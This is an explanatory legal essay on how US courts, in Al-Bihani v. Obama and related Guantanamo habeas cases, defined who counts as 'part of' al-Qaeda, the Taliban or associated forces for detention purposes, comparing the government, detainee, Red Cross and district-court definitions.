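# The "part of al-Qaeda" detention standard in Al-Bihani, Awad and Bensayah

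## What did the courts have to decide, and under what law?

American courts use the "part of" test to decide whether the government may hold a man without trial at Guantanamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba. Under the test, the government may hold anyone who was part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force, meaning an armed group that fights alongside them against the United States or its partners. Al-Qaeda carried out the September 11, 2001 attacks, and the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan at the time, sheltered it. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, developed the test in *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010) and, later that year, in *Awad v. Obama* and *Bensayah v. Obama*. Judges look at what a man did in relation to the group, and he can be "part of" it without a place in its chain of command.

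All three men had petitioned for habeas corpus, the court procedure by which a prisoner makes the government justify holding him. The judges in *Al-Bihani* saw two large questions in such a petition: whom the President may lawfully detain, and what procedure a detainee gets when he says he is not one of those people. They observed that the Supreme Court had given "scant guidance" on both.

### The statute, and what the Supreme Court read into it

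The detentions rest on the U.S. Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), or AUMF, which became law a week after the September 11 attacks. Its operative provision, section 2(a), lets the President use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organization or person that, in his judgment, "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or that "harbored such organizations or persons". The force must be intended to prevent further international terrorism against the United States by the same nations, organizations or persons.

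The resolution does not mention detention, capture or prisoners, nor does it mention members. A man who helped to plan the hijackings is plainly one of the "persons" in the text. But a recruit who reached Afghanistan in the summer of 2001, trained for a few weeks and had never heard of the plot did not plan the attacks or harbour anyone. If the statute covers him, it is because al-Qaeda is one of the "organizations". Force can be used on an organization only by using it on the people who make it up, so someone has to decide who those people are.

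In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the missing word "detention." Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen born in Louisiana, moved to Saudi Arabia as a child. In 2001 the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition at war with the Taliban, seized him in Afghanistan and later turned him over to the US military. The government's only evidence was a declaration by Michael Mobbs, a Defense Department official. Mobbs said Hamdi had joined a Taliban unit, trained with weapons, and surrendered with the unit, giving up an assault rifle. Hamdi's father said his 20-year-old son was on his first trip alone, had gone to do relief work, and was trapped by the war.

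No opinion in the case won a majority. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a plurality of four, reasoned that Congress had authorised "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks and clearly meant to reach people who fought for the Taliban. She concluded that holding captured fighters is "so fundamental and accepted an incident to war" that such force includes it, even though the AUMF does not specifically mention detention. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on other points, agreed that the President had the power to detain. His vote gave that view a majority, as Elsea and Garcia (2011) explain in *Judicial Activity Concerning Enemy Combatant Detainees*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service. Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought that the AUMF did not authorise Hamdi's detention. Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens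 would have required a criminal charge unless Congress suspended habeas corpus.

The plurality reasoned that the government may hold a captured fighter only while the fight lasts, because the purpose of detention is to stop him from going back to it. O'Connor recognized that nobody expected a formal ceasefire in this war, and that Hamdi could spend the rest of his life in custody if the government still considered it unwon two generations later. But American troops were still fighting the Taliban in 2004, so she concluded that the usual understanding held for the time being. If the conflict turned out to be entirely unlike the wars that had shaped the rules, that understanding "may unravel". She drew all of this from the laws of war, the treaties and customs that govern armed conflict, and judges later disagreed about how much that reliance commits them to.

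*Hamdi* settles much less about who counts as an enemy fighter. The government defined such a fighter to the Court as someone who was "part of or supporting" forces hostile to America or its coalition partners in Afghanistan, and who had "engaged in an armed conflict against the United States" there. The plurality ruled only on that description, noting that the government had never given any court its full criteria. In a footnote, it left the lower courts to define the "permissible bounds of the category" as cases reached them.

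For four years the courts could do little to review the detentions at Guantanamo, because Congress and the Supreme Court disagreed over whether foreigners held there could go to court at all. The U.S. Supreme Court settled that question in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). By five votes to four, the justices held that the Constitution guarantees these prisoners habeas corpus, and they struck down the part of a 2006 statute that had taken it away. They left open how much the government had to prove ("a matter to be determined") and expressly did not address the content of the law that governs the detentions.

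Congress could have filled the gap, but it showed little interest, and the Obama administration decided not to ask it to, according to *The Emerging Law of Detention*, a Brookings Institution study by Wittes, Chesney and Benhalim (2010). (Two of the three had argued for legislation, as they disclose.) That left judges to write the rules case by case.

### How a Guantanamo case runs

The federal district court in Washington hears all of these petitions, and the D.C. Circuit reviews its rulings. The majority in *Boumediene* had encouraged sending the cases to a single district to reduce the burden on the government. In July 2008 the district court assigned more than 100 of them to Judge Thomas Hogan for common management, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re: Guantanamo Bay Detainee Litigation*, though each detainee's own judge still decided whether he could be held.

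Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the main opinion in *Al-Bihani*, also wrote a separate opinion doubting that this was a good way to make law. She argued that judge-made rules improve when many courts hear many cases over a long time. Guantanamo had a limited number of prisoners, a single line of courts and a war in progress. Once the D.C. Circuit interprets "part of", its interpretation governs every remaining Guantanamo case unless the court sitting en banc (all its active judges together), the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

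The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that its claim is more likely true than not. Hogan adopted that rule in November 2008 and rejected the government's request for a presumption in favour of its evidence, and most of his colleagues followed him. Because Ghaleb Al-Bihani faced detention with no end date, his lawyers asked for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, or at least for "clear and convincing" evidence. The D.C. Circuit refused, holding that the Constitution permits the preponderance standard. In a footnote, it left open whether a weaker standard, such as reasonable suspicion, might also be enough.

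This is in some tension with *Hamdi*. The plurality would have let the burden shift to the prisoner once the government produced credible evidence, and the prisoner would then have had to answer with something more persuasive. O'Connor thought this would still protect "the errant tourist, embedded journalist, or local aid worker". The *Al-Bihani* panel treated this scheme as equivalent to the preponderance standard. Wittes and colleagues are unconvinced, and they seem to be right, because if the government has to meet that standard before the burden shifts, it is hard to see what a presumption in favor of its evidence adds.

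In the trial court, the burden of proof affected outcomes. Wittes and colleagues describe three cases in which the judge doubted the detainee's story but ruled for him because the government had not proved its own version. In one of them, *Mohammed v. Obama*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the detainee even though she called his account "patently fantastic" and found that he had used false passports and stayed in an Afghan guesthouse with direct ties to al-Qaeda. By late January 2010, the press had counted 32 wins for detainees and nine for the government. That count somewhat overstates the detainees' success, since 17 of the 32 were Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority from western China, whose detention as enemy combatants the government had already stopped defending.

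Much of the evidence in these cases is hearsay, a statement by someone who does not come to court to answer questions about it. Typical examples are an interrogator's written report of what a prisoner said through an interpreter and an intelligence diagram of al-Qaeda's leadership. The *Al-Bihani* panel held that hearsay is "always admissible" in these cases and that the judge must decide how much it is worth. The panel gave two main reasons. The constitutional right to confront witnesses applies only in criminal prosecutions, and the rules that exclude hearsay exist largely to protect juries, whereas an experienced judge can be trusted to discount a weak report.

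A prisoner has some ways to challenge the government's case. The government must share the documents it relies on and any evidence helpful to him that it finds while preparing its case. Under the trial court's order in *Al Bihani v. Bush* (2008), his lawyers may attack the credibility and weight of any hearsay. But the law bars the prisoner himself from listening to the classified parts of the hearing.

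### Status, conduct and crime

In wartime a state may detain a man because of what he is, because of something he did, or as punishment for a crime. These grounds are easy to confuse, but what must be proved in these cases depends on which one applies.

An ordinary prisoner of war is detained for his status. His captor may hold him because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, even if he never fought. Detention for conduct requires an act, such as a civilian firing on troops. Al-Bihani argued that only an act of this sort could justify holding him, since he had served in no state's army and had never fired his weapon in combat.

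Criminal punishment also looks back to an act, but it assigns blame. It requires a charge, a trial and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a prison term normally has a set length. Wartime detention has none of these features and is not supposed to need them, because captivity in war is "neither revenge, nor punishment", in the words of a Nuremberg tribunal that the *Hamdi* plurality adopted. A convict can be better off than a wartime detainee in one respect, because he may know when he will be released. The *Boumediene* majority had this point in mind when it warned that a mistaken finding could lead to detention for "a generation or more".

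Under the definition in *Hamdi*, the prisoner had to be part of hostile forces or supporting them, and he himself had to have engaged in armed conflict. The definition that the trial court applied to Al-Bihani in 2009 covered anyone who was "part of or supporting" the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces "that are engaged in hostilities" against America or its partners. Because this definition required only the forces to be engaged in fighting, whether a prisoner could be held depended far more on the meaning of "part of".

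The test concerns a man's status, but his conduct still matters as evidence. A judge cannot look up whether he was part of al-Qaeda and has to infer it from what he did, so lawyers argue almost entirely about conduct, such as where he travelled, who housed him and whether he carried a gun.

### Belonging to a group that keeps no roll

A court seldom has to infer whether someone belongs to a regular army, because a soldier has a uniform, a rank and a name on a list. In *Ex parte Quirin*, the 1942 Supreme Court case about German saboteurs that the *Hamdi* plurality relied on, nobody contested that the men belonged to enemy forces. The petitioners in *Boumediene*, by contrast, all denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and not all of them had been captured in Afghanistan. A clandestine group has reason to hide who its members are, and it issues no proof of membership that a court can inspect.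 Brown acknowledged this difficulty when she wrote that Al-Bihani's acts with his unit strongly suggested he was part of it, "in the absence of an official membership card".

The lack of membership records was only part of the difficulty. Wittes and colleagues point out that at least some of the groups in these cases are closer to loose networks of associates than to hierarchies. In a network, there may be no settled fact about who is a member, so even a complete register might not resolve the question. For example, it may be unclear whether a man belongs if he lends a house to fighters, carries money, or trains for a month and goes home. Judge Stephen Williams, the third member of the *Al-Bihani* panel, called both "part of" and "supported" highly elastic terms, "ranging from core membership and support to vague affiliation and cheerleading".

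Without membership cards to rely on, a court has to choose another test for whether someone was part of al-Qaeda. Before 2010, the most widely accepted test among the trial judges was whether the person took orders within the group and carried them out.

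## What definitions of membership were on offer before 2010?

The trial judges arrived at that test in the spring of 2009, after the government had proposed a broad definition and the detainees a narrow one. In *Gherebi v. Obama* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes two earlier attempts at a definition, neither of which gave him much guidance. In 2008 Judge Richard Leon adopted the Defense Department's 2004 wording, "part of or supporting" enemy forces, because he did not think judges should draft definitions.

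The same year, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit tried to define an enemy combatant in the case of Ali al-Marri, a Qatari living in Illinois who the government alleged was an al-Qaeda sleeper agent. The nine judges produced four opinions on the definition. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson would have required that a person belong to the group and also knowingly plan or do something harmful to further its military goals. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment in March 2009, after the government had moved al-Marri to the ordinary criminal courts, so none of the four opinions was binding.

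### The government's memorandum of March 2009

Less than an hour after Barack Obama's inauguration, government lawyers asked Walton for time to reconsider their position. On March 13, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Respondents' Memorandum Regarding the Government's Detention Authority*, they argued that the President could hold those behind the September 11 attacks and those who harboured them, which nobody disputed. They said he could also hold people who "were part of, or substantially supported," the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces.

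The previous administration had claimed power over anyone "supporting" such forces. Walton thought the addition of "substantially" would strike a casual reader as "a distinction of purely metaphysical difference", particularly since the Department declined to define the word. The Department said that unwitting or insignificant help did not justify detention and left everything else to be decided case by case.

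They also stopped using the term "enemy combatant". Under the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the laws of war, combatants have the right to fight and, if captured, to be treated as prisoners of war, but this status exists only in wars between states. As long as the government called the prisoners combatants, their lawyers could reply that a member of al-Qaeda fails the treaty definition and must therefore be a civilian. Once the government dropped the label, it could argue that such a member was neither a combatant nor a civilian, and that it could hold him as a member of an enemy armed group.

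The Department of Justice described its detention authority as "necessarily informed by" the laws of war. Those laws developed mainly for wars between states, so the Department proposed that, by analogy, the President could hold a man if someone in a comparable position in a conventional war could be detained. This leaves judges a lot of discretion, because they must first decide what position in an army a man's dealings with al-Qaeda resemble.

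The Department listed kinds of evidence that someone was "part of" al-Qaeda but did not define the phrase. An oath of loyalty was a formal sign of membership, while functional signs included training with al-Qaeda, which a stay at one of its safehouses might indicate, and taking up a position with enemy forces. The lawyers argued that courts had to consider all the evidence together because such groups keep no membership roll. They did not say how many signs were enough, or whether any one of them was enough by itself. This was a large gap, since government counsel told a court in April that "part of" would "do the most work in most of the cases".

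### The detainees' definition

The detainees' lawyers replied a week later with a joint brief in *Gherebi v. Obama* (2009), arguing that the laws of war allow an army to detain only two groups as fighters. The first is members of a state's armed forces, and of certain militias that the Geneva Conventions treat in the same way, who can be detained because of their status. The second is civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, who can be detained only because of that conduct. Neither administration had ever claimed that a Guantanamo prisoner belonged to the first group, since he would then have been entitled to full prisoner-of-war protection. On this view, the government would therefore have to prove that each man had personally taken part in the fighting.

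The brief's best point is that the government wanted to hold members of al-Qaeda as it would hold enemy soldiers, because they belonged to the group, while denying them the protections that soldiers get in return. The lawyers accused the government of "deliberately conflating" the two categories.

The detainees' lawyers based their definition on "direct participation in hostilities". The term comes from two 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The lawyers read this to mean action on the battlefield with a direct causal link to harm, which would seem to leave out a commander who never goes near the front. Their expert witness, Professor Gary Solis, did not accept this narrow reading. He thought that senior terrorist leaders and weapons makers take a direct part continually, and that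 Osama bin Laden was a lawful target wherever he was and whatever he was doing. At a hearing in April, the lawyers also backed away from the idea that the government could detain a civilian only if it caught him in the act.

One prisoner, Majid Khan, went further and argued that the government had to charge men like him in a civilian court or let them go. Walton replied that on this theory the army could kill bin Laden but not detain him.

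### The Red Cross and "continuous combat function"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, had been working on the meaning of direct participation since 2003. It held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, and its legal adviser Nils Melzer then wrote up its position. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, sets three requirements:

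- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- The act must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, or be an integral part of an operation that does.
- The person must be acting in support of one side and against another.

Planting a roadside bomb meets the second requirement, but buying the parts does not, even though the bomb could not exist without them. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without him.

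A civilian who does one of these things loses his protection only while he is doing it. But Melzer accepts that people in an armed group are not civilians if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding such acts. Krebsbach (2017) writes in *Totality of the Circumstances*, a comparison of the guidance with the US Defense Department's manual, that such a person "effectively becomes a combatant". A recruit whom the group has trained and armed to fight for it can qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not qualify, however long they serve, unless they also take a direct part in the fighting.

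One odd result of Melzer's definition is that an army cook counts as a member of the armed forces even if he never fights, while a man who does the same job for an armed group remains a civilian, because providing food is only indirect participation in hostilities. Melzer explains the difference by noting that domestic law normally settles who belongs to an army, but nothing comparable exists for an armed group. If soldiers relied on family ties or loose affiliation instead, he argues, they would mistakenly kill civilians.

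The guidance is not binding, and it concerns whom soldiers may attack. Melzer states that its conclusions are not meant to settle the status or rights of people already in custody, which limits how far a detainee could rely on it. The Justice Department had argued that if an army may attack someone, it may certainly capture him. But permission to detain someone does not imply permission to attack him. An army might be forbidden to attack a cook and still be allowed to detain him, because a mistaken detention, unlike a mistaken killing, can be corrected.

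### The command-structure test

On April 22, 2009, Walton rejected the detainees' definition. He reasoned that the Geneva Conventions limit a state's powers in war but do not grant them. In a war with a non-state group, the group's members therefore cannot claim a combatant's privileges, but their lack of combatant status does not make them all civilians.

Walton found support in Common Article 3, which appears in each of the Geneva Conventions and covers wars other than those between states. It protects people who take no active part in the fighting, "including members of armed forces who have laid down their arms". Walton inferred that members who have not laid down their arms count as taking an active part simply because they are members. Melzer infers much the same from this wording, and he also worries that the alternative would make a rebel force's entire army part of the civilian population.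 He and Walton disagree about who belongs to that army.

Walton based his definition on the treaty provisions on regular and irregular forces, which describe groups organised under a responsible command. A member had to have "some sort of 'structured' role in the 'hierarchy'", so sympathy or association was not enough. Borrowing a phrase from a 2005 article by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, he wrote that the "key question" is whether an individual receives and executes orders from "the enemy force's combat apparatus". Propagandists and financiers outside the command structure might be members of al-Qaeda "in an abstract sense", but they were not part of its armed forces, and the government could detain them only if they took a direct part in the fighting. Walton kept the phrase "substantially supported" but read it to cover only members of the enemy's armed forces.

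Four weeks later Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia adopted most of this reasoning in *Hamlily v. Obama*, though he rejected support as a separate ground for detention. His "key inquiry" was whether a man "functions or participates within or under the command structure" of the group, which he explained as whether the man "receives and executes orders or directions". Two days after that, in *Mattan v. Obama* (2009), Judge Royce Lamberth of the same court drew on his colleagues' opinions to set the standard for eight more detainees.

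Bates's wording was looser than Walton's, though judges and lawyers tend to treat the two versions as one test, and in most cases they would give the same result. Where Walton referred to the "combat apparatus", Bates referred to the whole organisation, and he added "directions" to "orders". He also wrote that a court might find a man to be part of al-Qaeda if he gave it "frequent substantive assistance", whether "operational, financial or otherwise". Read literally, that could include a regular financier who takes no orders, whom Walton had expressly excluded. But Bates, relying on a concession by the government, also held that nobody becomes part of al-Qaeda unwittingly, a limit Walton had not spelled out.

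Bates wrote that no customary international law existed on whether a state may detain members of such groups for membership alone, and he found only that the laws of war did not prohibit it. Neither judge cited Melzer's guidance, which might have sharpened the disagreement over non-fighters. The ICRC had adopted the guidance in February, but its journal did not publish the text online until June, and in May Bates still described the project as under way.

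The "command-structure test" was already a functional test, and the function that counted most was obeying orders, although its name and Walton's talk of hierarchy suggest a search for rank or formal enrolment. Walton's examples concern people who house, feed or transport fighters, and he sorts them by what they do and at whose direction. Bates called his own approach "more functional than formal". He wrote that whether a man thought of himself as a member could be relevant but was not necessarily the key.

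### A fighter, a cook and a host

Three hypothetical men in Afghanistan in late 2001 show where the definitions diverge. The first is a fighter who belongs to an al-Qaeda unit, obeys its commander and has shot at American troops. The second is a cook who feeds the same unit on the same commander's orders and has never picked up a weapon. The third is a sympathiser who admires al-Qaeda and lets its members sleep at his house, but takes no orders from the group.

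| Definition | Fighter | Cook | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government: part of, or substantially supported | Detainable | Detainable | Detainable if his help is knowing and substantial |
| Detainees: direct participation | Detainable | Not detainable | Not detainable |
| Red Cross: continuous combat function (for attack only) | Member | Civilian | Civilian |
| Walton: orders from the combat apparatus | Detainable | Detainable | Not detainable |
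| Bates: command structure of the organisation | Detainable | Detainable | Probably not, unless his help is frequent and substantive |

Everyone agrees about the fighter only because he has fired his gun. If he had trained and taken up his post, but the war had ended before he saw an American, he would go free on the detainees' strict reading. The Justice Department would hold him, citing the Supreme Court's view in *Quirin* that a member of enemy forces need not have attempted any hostile act. He would probably already be a member under Melzer's guidance.

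The definitions differed on whether they covered a man who had quit and gone home before his capture. In the *Gherebi v. Obama* brief, the detainees' lawyers compared him to a retired soldier, whom no army may detain for his past service, but they accepted that a fighter in flight may only be hiding until he can strike again. The government thought it made no difference that a man had tried to flee the battle or hide in a place like Pakistan. Walton required membership at the time of capture. Bates's formula covers people who "are or were" part of the enemy forces, which on its face would include someone who had left.

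The definitions differ most sharply over how to treat a cook. In a footnote, Walton answered a scholar who thought that only fighters should be open to attack throughout their membership. An al-Qaeda cook who has trained at a camp and sworn allegiance to bin Laden, Walton wrote, is "no less dangerous than his comrade guarding the camp entrance", because his commander can hand him a rifle at any time. The argument is good for the cook Walton describes, but it relies heavily on the training and the oath, and his test requires neither. A cook who has never held a gun is a less obvious threat, yet under his test that cook is also detainable if he takes orders from the combat apparatus.

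It can also be hard to say what counts as an order. If a village baker sells bread to the unit, and the commander tells him to bring forty loaves every evening, he may not dare refuse. He would be obeying the commander, but it would be strange to call him part of al-Qaeda's forces. Neither judge explained how to distinguish a command within the group from a demand on an outsider.

The test could distinguish a member from a sympathiser when both had lodged fighters, which a rule based on acts alone could not do. Walton considered a member whom al-Qaeda had "tasked with housing" its fighters detainable, but not a father who sheltered his son out of family loyalty, provided the father had no role of his own in the chain of command. Bates repeated the example but wrote only that the father was "likely" not detainable. The government's definition does not make this distinction, so the result for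 a host would depend on how substantial a judge found a few nights' lodging to be.

In January 2010, the detainee before the D.C. Circuit was a cook who had taken orders. When the court later rejected the command-structure test, it kept the functional approach and widened the range of functions that could make someone "part of" the group, rather than going back to oaths and membership lists.

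## Why was a brigade's cook held to be detainable in Al-Bihani?

Ghaleb Al-Bihani cooked for the 55th Arab Brigade, a paramilitary force that fought beside the Taliban against the Northern Alliance. He carried a rifle issued by the brigade but never fired it in combat. In January 2010 all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel agreed that the government could hold him. That result is unsurprising given what he admitted, but the judges' reasoning is easier to dispute. Judge Brown, whose opinion Judge Brett Kavanaugh joined, based her definition of who is detainable on statutes about military trials. She separately argued that the brigade had sheltered al-Qaeda.

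### What he admitted and what he denied

Al-Bihani is a Yemeni citizen from Saudi Arabia. In about May 2001 he answered a local sheikh's call to fight for the Taliban. A family friend met him in Pakistan and took him into Afghanistan, where he joined the brigade near the northern front. After American bombing began in October, the brigade retreated to a guesthouse, and its commander surrendered to the Northern Alliance. In 2002 the Alliance handed Al-Bihani to American forces, who sent him to Guantanamo. A government review board approved him for transfer only in May 2014, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ghaleb Nassar Al Bihani v. Barack Obama*.

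"I told them many times that I fought with the Taliban," Al-Bihani told a military tribunal at Guantanamo, according to the Long War Journal's *The jihadi brothers* (2009). That statement is hard to reconcile with his lawyers' later description of him as a kind of civilian contractor. But he denied having any role in al-Qaeda or ever intending to fight Americans.

From January 2002 to June 2005, Al-Bihani repeatedly told interrogators that he had trained at two al-Qaeda camps, al-Farouq and Khalid bin al-Walid, and sometimes described the instructors and their methods in detail. In June 2006 he told a military review hearing that he had never received any military training, but in a later interrogation he returned to his first account. Judge Leon, who decided the case in the trial court in January 2009, wrote in *Al Bihani v. Bush* that it was "tempting" to accept the admissions. He didn't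 decide whether to accept them because he thought the other evidence was enough.

No court found that Al-Bihani, unlike the cook in Judge Walton's footnote, had trained at a camp or sworn allegiance to bin Laden. On appeal, Al-Bihani also challenged Leon's rejection of 13 of his lawyers' 14 requests for documents and admissions. The panel reasoned that any mistake was harmless, because the rejected requests all concerned the camps and Leon had not relied on the camps in his decision.

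The government's files also contained allegations about his family, including a claim that six or seven Al-Bihani brothers worked for bin Laden. Neither court used this in its published reasoning.

| Alleged fact | Al-Bihani's position | Leon, 2009 | Panel majority, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stayed at al-Qaeda guesthouses | Admitted only that the houses had Taliban links | Found it proved | Did not rely on it |
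| He trained at two al-Qaeda camps | Admitted it, denied it, admitted it again; disputed it on appeal | Did not decide | Did not rely on it |
| He cooked for the brigade and carried its weapon | Admitted | Relied on it | Relied on it |
| He retreated and surrendered under orders | Admitted | Relied on it | Relied on it |
| Al-Qaeda members helped to command the brigade | The judges disagreed about whether he had admitted it | Found it proved | Relied on it |

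Leon ruled against Al-Bihani mainly because he had supported the enemy. Leon quoted a saying he credited to Napoleon, "an army marches on its stomach," and reasoned that helping to feed more than 150 fighters was ample support, whether or not Al-Bihani ever fired a shot.

Leon found the retreat "particularly telling". Al-Bihani left the front only after the American bombing had started and his commander had ordered him to leave. Still armed, he travelled with Taliban forces in Taliban trucks to a house where the unit planned to prepare for its next mission. According to the television station 6abc, Al-Bihani listened to the ruling by telephone from Guantanamo, but the line failed before Leon quoted Napoleon. One of Al-Bihani's lawyers complained that the government had locked him up for more than seven years "on allegations of being a cook".

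### From military trial to detention

The panel had to decide whether any statute justified the "part of or supporting" definition that Leon had applied. The AUMF does not mention members or supporters, so Brown turned to two later laws on military commissions, the military courts that try foreign prisoners for war crimes and related offences. Congress passed the first Military Commissions Act in 2006, after the Supreme Court struck down the commissions that President George W. Bush had set up on his own authority. Congress replaced the Act's main provisions in October 2009.

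Brown's argument has five steps:

1. The AUMF allows the President to use necessary and appropriate force, which includes detention under *Hamdi*.
2. In the two Military Commissions Acts, Congress defined the people whom a commission may try.
3. The government may detain anyone whom it may try before a commission. Its power to detain is in fact wider, because it may also hold ordinary prisoners of war.
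4. The people whom a commission may try include those who are part of forces associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and those who "purposefully and materially" support such forces in hostilities against America's coalition partners.
5. Al-Bihani was part of such a force. Even if he was only a contractor, he supported it by cooking and carrying arms.

The fourth step does not fit the statute in force when Brown wrote. The 2006 definition, reproduced in the ICRC's *Military Commission Act of 2006*, covered anyone who had engaged in hostilities or had purposefully and materially supported them. It added in brackets "including a person who is part of the Taliban, al Qaeda, or associated forces". Congress dropped those words in 2009. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *§ 948a. Definitions* (2024), allows a commission to try people who engaged in hostilities, purposefully and materially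 supported them, or were part of al-Qaeda at the time of the alleged offence. The membership provision does not mention the Taliban or associated forces.

Brown's reference to "associated" forces therefore came from a definition that Congress had replaced ten weeks before her decision. The difference matters for Al-Bihani because she treated his brigade as affiliated with al-Qaeda rather than as al-Qaeda itself. Under the 2009 text, the government could not have put him before a commission merely because he belonged to the brigade. It would have had to show that he had fought or had knowingly helped others to fight.

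Even the 2006 wording may not have made membership sufficient for trial. The appeals court for the military commissions considered the words in brackets in 2007, in the case of Omar Khadr, a Canadian prisoner. Elsea (2013) explains in *The Military Commissions Act of 2009 (MCA 2009)* that the court refused to treat every member of the Taliban, al-Qaeda or an associated force as an unlawful combatant. A member also had to have engaged in hostilities or purposefully and materially supported them. Brown did not discuss that ruling. If the ruling was right, neither Act made membership of an associated force a sufficient ground for trial, so neither can show that it is sufficient for detention.

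The third step, inferring who may be detained from who may be tried, also has problems. Congress introduced the definitions with the words "In this chapter", and the chapter concerns military commissions. Elsea notes that the definition does not describe whom the government may detain under the AUMF. The legislators who settled the final text in 2009 wrote in their report on the bill that the definition was "not intended to address the scope of the authority" to detain people under the laws of war or for any other purpose. Brown called the Acts "illuminating" on the scope of detention authority and did not mention the report.

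A power to try someone also normally carries only a limited power to hold him. In *The Power To Detain*, Hathaway, Adelsberg and colleagues give the example of a murder suspect, whom the government may lock up only if it intends to prosecute him for murder. They conclude that the panel "erred" in using a law about trials to justify open-ended detention of people whom the government might never charge. They add that a power to prosecute does not always include a power to detain, since some offences, such as minor traffic violations, carry only a fine. This second objection does little to weaken Brown's argument because, as they acknowledge, commissions try far more serious offences.

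The murder comparison is stronger, but Brown could reply that she was comparing groups of people, and that military commissions are not ordinary criminal courts. After the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that the military could not try civilians on friendly territory while the civilian courts were open. In *Quirin* it allowed a military trial because the defendants were enemy fighters. If Congress has classed a man as an enemy fighter in order to try him, it would be odd if the army had to free him as a civilian once prosecutors decided not to bring charges.

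That reply works well for someone who was a fighter or a member of an enemy force, but less well for a supporter. Elsea warns that Congress never explained what counts as supporting hostilities, and that a broad reading could bring civilians before military courts that should not try them. If a commission can try some civilians, its power to try a man does not show that he is an enemy fighter. Brown's inference is therefore most persuasive for members of forces like the 55th, whom the 2009 definition does not mention, and least persuasive for supporters, whom it does mention.

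Meeting the definition is also not enough to make a person triable. Prosecutors must charge him with an offence that a commission can hear, generally one connected with hostilities. Brown used the definition without this requirement, so the group she described is larger than the one Congress exposed to trial.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless kept her reading. In a footnote to the later case *Ali v. Obama*, which the legal research site Cetient reproduces, the court cited *Al-Bihani* and the 2009 Act as authority for detaining both members and people who gave purposeful and material support. By then the court could also cite a statute specifically on detention, so it had less need to infer the power to detain from the power to try.

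### Did the brigade "harbor" al-Qaeda?

Brown's second argument rests on the AUMF and does not need the Military Commissions Acts. The AUMF covers organizations that "harbored" those behind the September 11 attacks, and the Taliban had harboured al-Qaeda. The 55th Arab Brigade helped keep the Taliban in power by fighting the Northern Alliance. Brown wrote that the "actual and foreseeable result" was to preserve al-Qaeda's safe haven. She concluded that the brigade had itself harboured al-Qaeda, and that the government could therefore detain the brigade's members and supporters.

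This stretches the word "harbour" a long way. A government harbours a group when it lets the group live and train on its territory, but the brigade had no territory to offer. On Brown's reasoning, an organization harbours al-Qaeda if it helps to defend a government that does so, even if the consequence is only foreseeable and not intended. That could cover many organizations that helped the Taliban stay in power but had no dealings with al-Qaeda.

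Williams accepted the argument and gave a better reason for it. He wrote that if the AUMF did not cover the brigade, the American campaign that began on October 7, 2001 was illegal under domestic law whenever it struck the brigade's fighters. He thought Congress could not have meant that, since the whole purpose of the campaign was to drive out the Taliban and the forces defending them. This is a persuasive reason to think the AUMF covers the brigade in some way, but it does not show that "harbored" is the right word. A court could reach the same result by reasoning that force against the Taliban must include force against units fighting at their side.

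Al-Bihani's lawyers replied that the brigade had been at war only with the Northern Alliance, and that the rules on neutrality required the United States to give it a chance to stay out of the new conflict before attacking it. Brown answered that those rules had only ever protected states, and that applying them to an irregular force would be like treating "a local chapter of the Freemasons" as a sovereign nation. The panel also rejected the argument that the war in which Al-Bihani was captured had ended.

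The "harbored" argument identifies the brigade as an enemy organization, but it cannot show that any particular man belonged to it. The panel still had to look at what Al-Bihani did to decide whether he was part of the brigade.

### In place of a membership card

Brown relied on four admitted facts to show that Al-Bihani was part of the brigade: he went with it onto the battlefield, carried a weapon it had issued, cooked for it, and retreated and surrendered under its orders. She did not rank these facts or say how many a court would need in another case.

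Of the four facts, the weapon and the orders are the stronger evidence. A hired cook might also live near the front and flee with the unit when bombs began to fall, because he would have few other ways out. Surrendering with everyone else adds little. By giving Al-Bihani a rifle, the brigade put him in a position to fight if it needed him. He was also subject to its commander, who decided when he left the front and when he surrendered. He had travelled to Afghanistan to fight for the side that the brigade was defending, although Brown did not list this among the four facts.

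Al-Bihani would probably have lost under the command-structure test as well, since he took and carried out orders in a fighting unit. The panel did not discuss that test and had no need to choose between it and a broader one. *Al-Bihani* shows that an armed cook who obeys orders can be part of an enemy force, but it leaves open whether someone who takes no orders can be.

Brown acknowledged that the facts in other, less clear cases might indicate "only support, only membership, or neither". She declined to set the outer limits of either ground. But she held that either was enough for detention, so a court could uphold detention for support without finding membership. There was a separate dispute over whether that part of the ruling was necessary to decide the case.

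In footnote 2, Brown wrote that the panel did not need the evidence about training camps and guesthouses. She added that such evidence would seem to justify detaining a foreigner seized abroad "overwhelmingly, if not definitively", if it supported the military's "reasonable belief" that he had attended an al-Qaeda camp or visited an al-Qaeda guesthouse.

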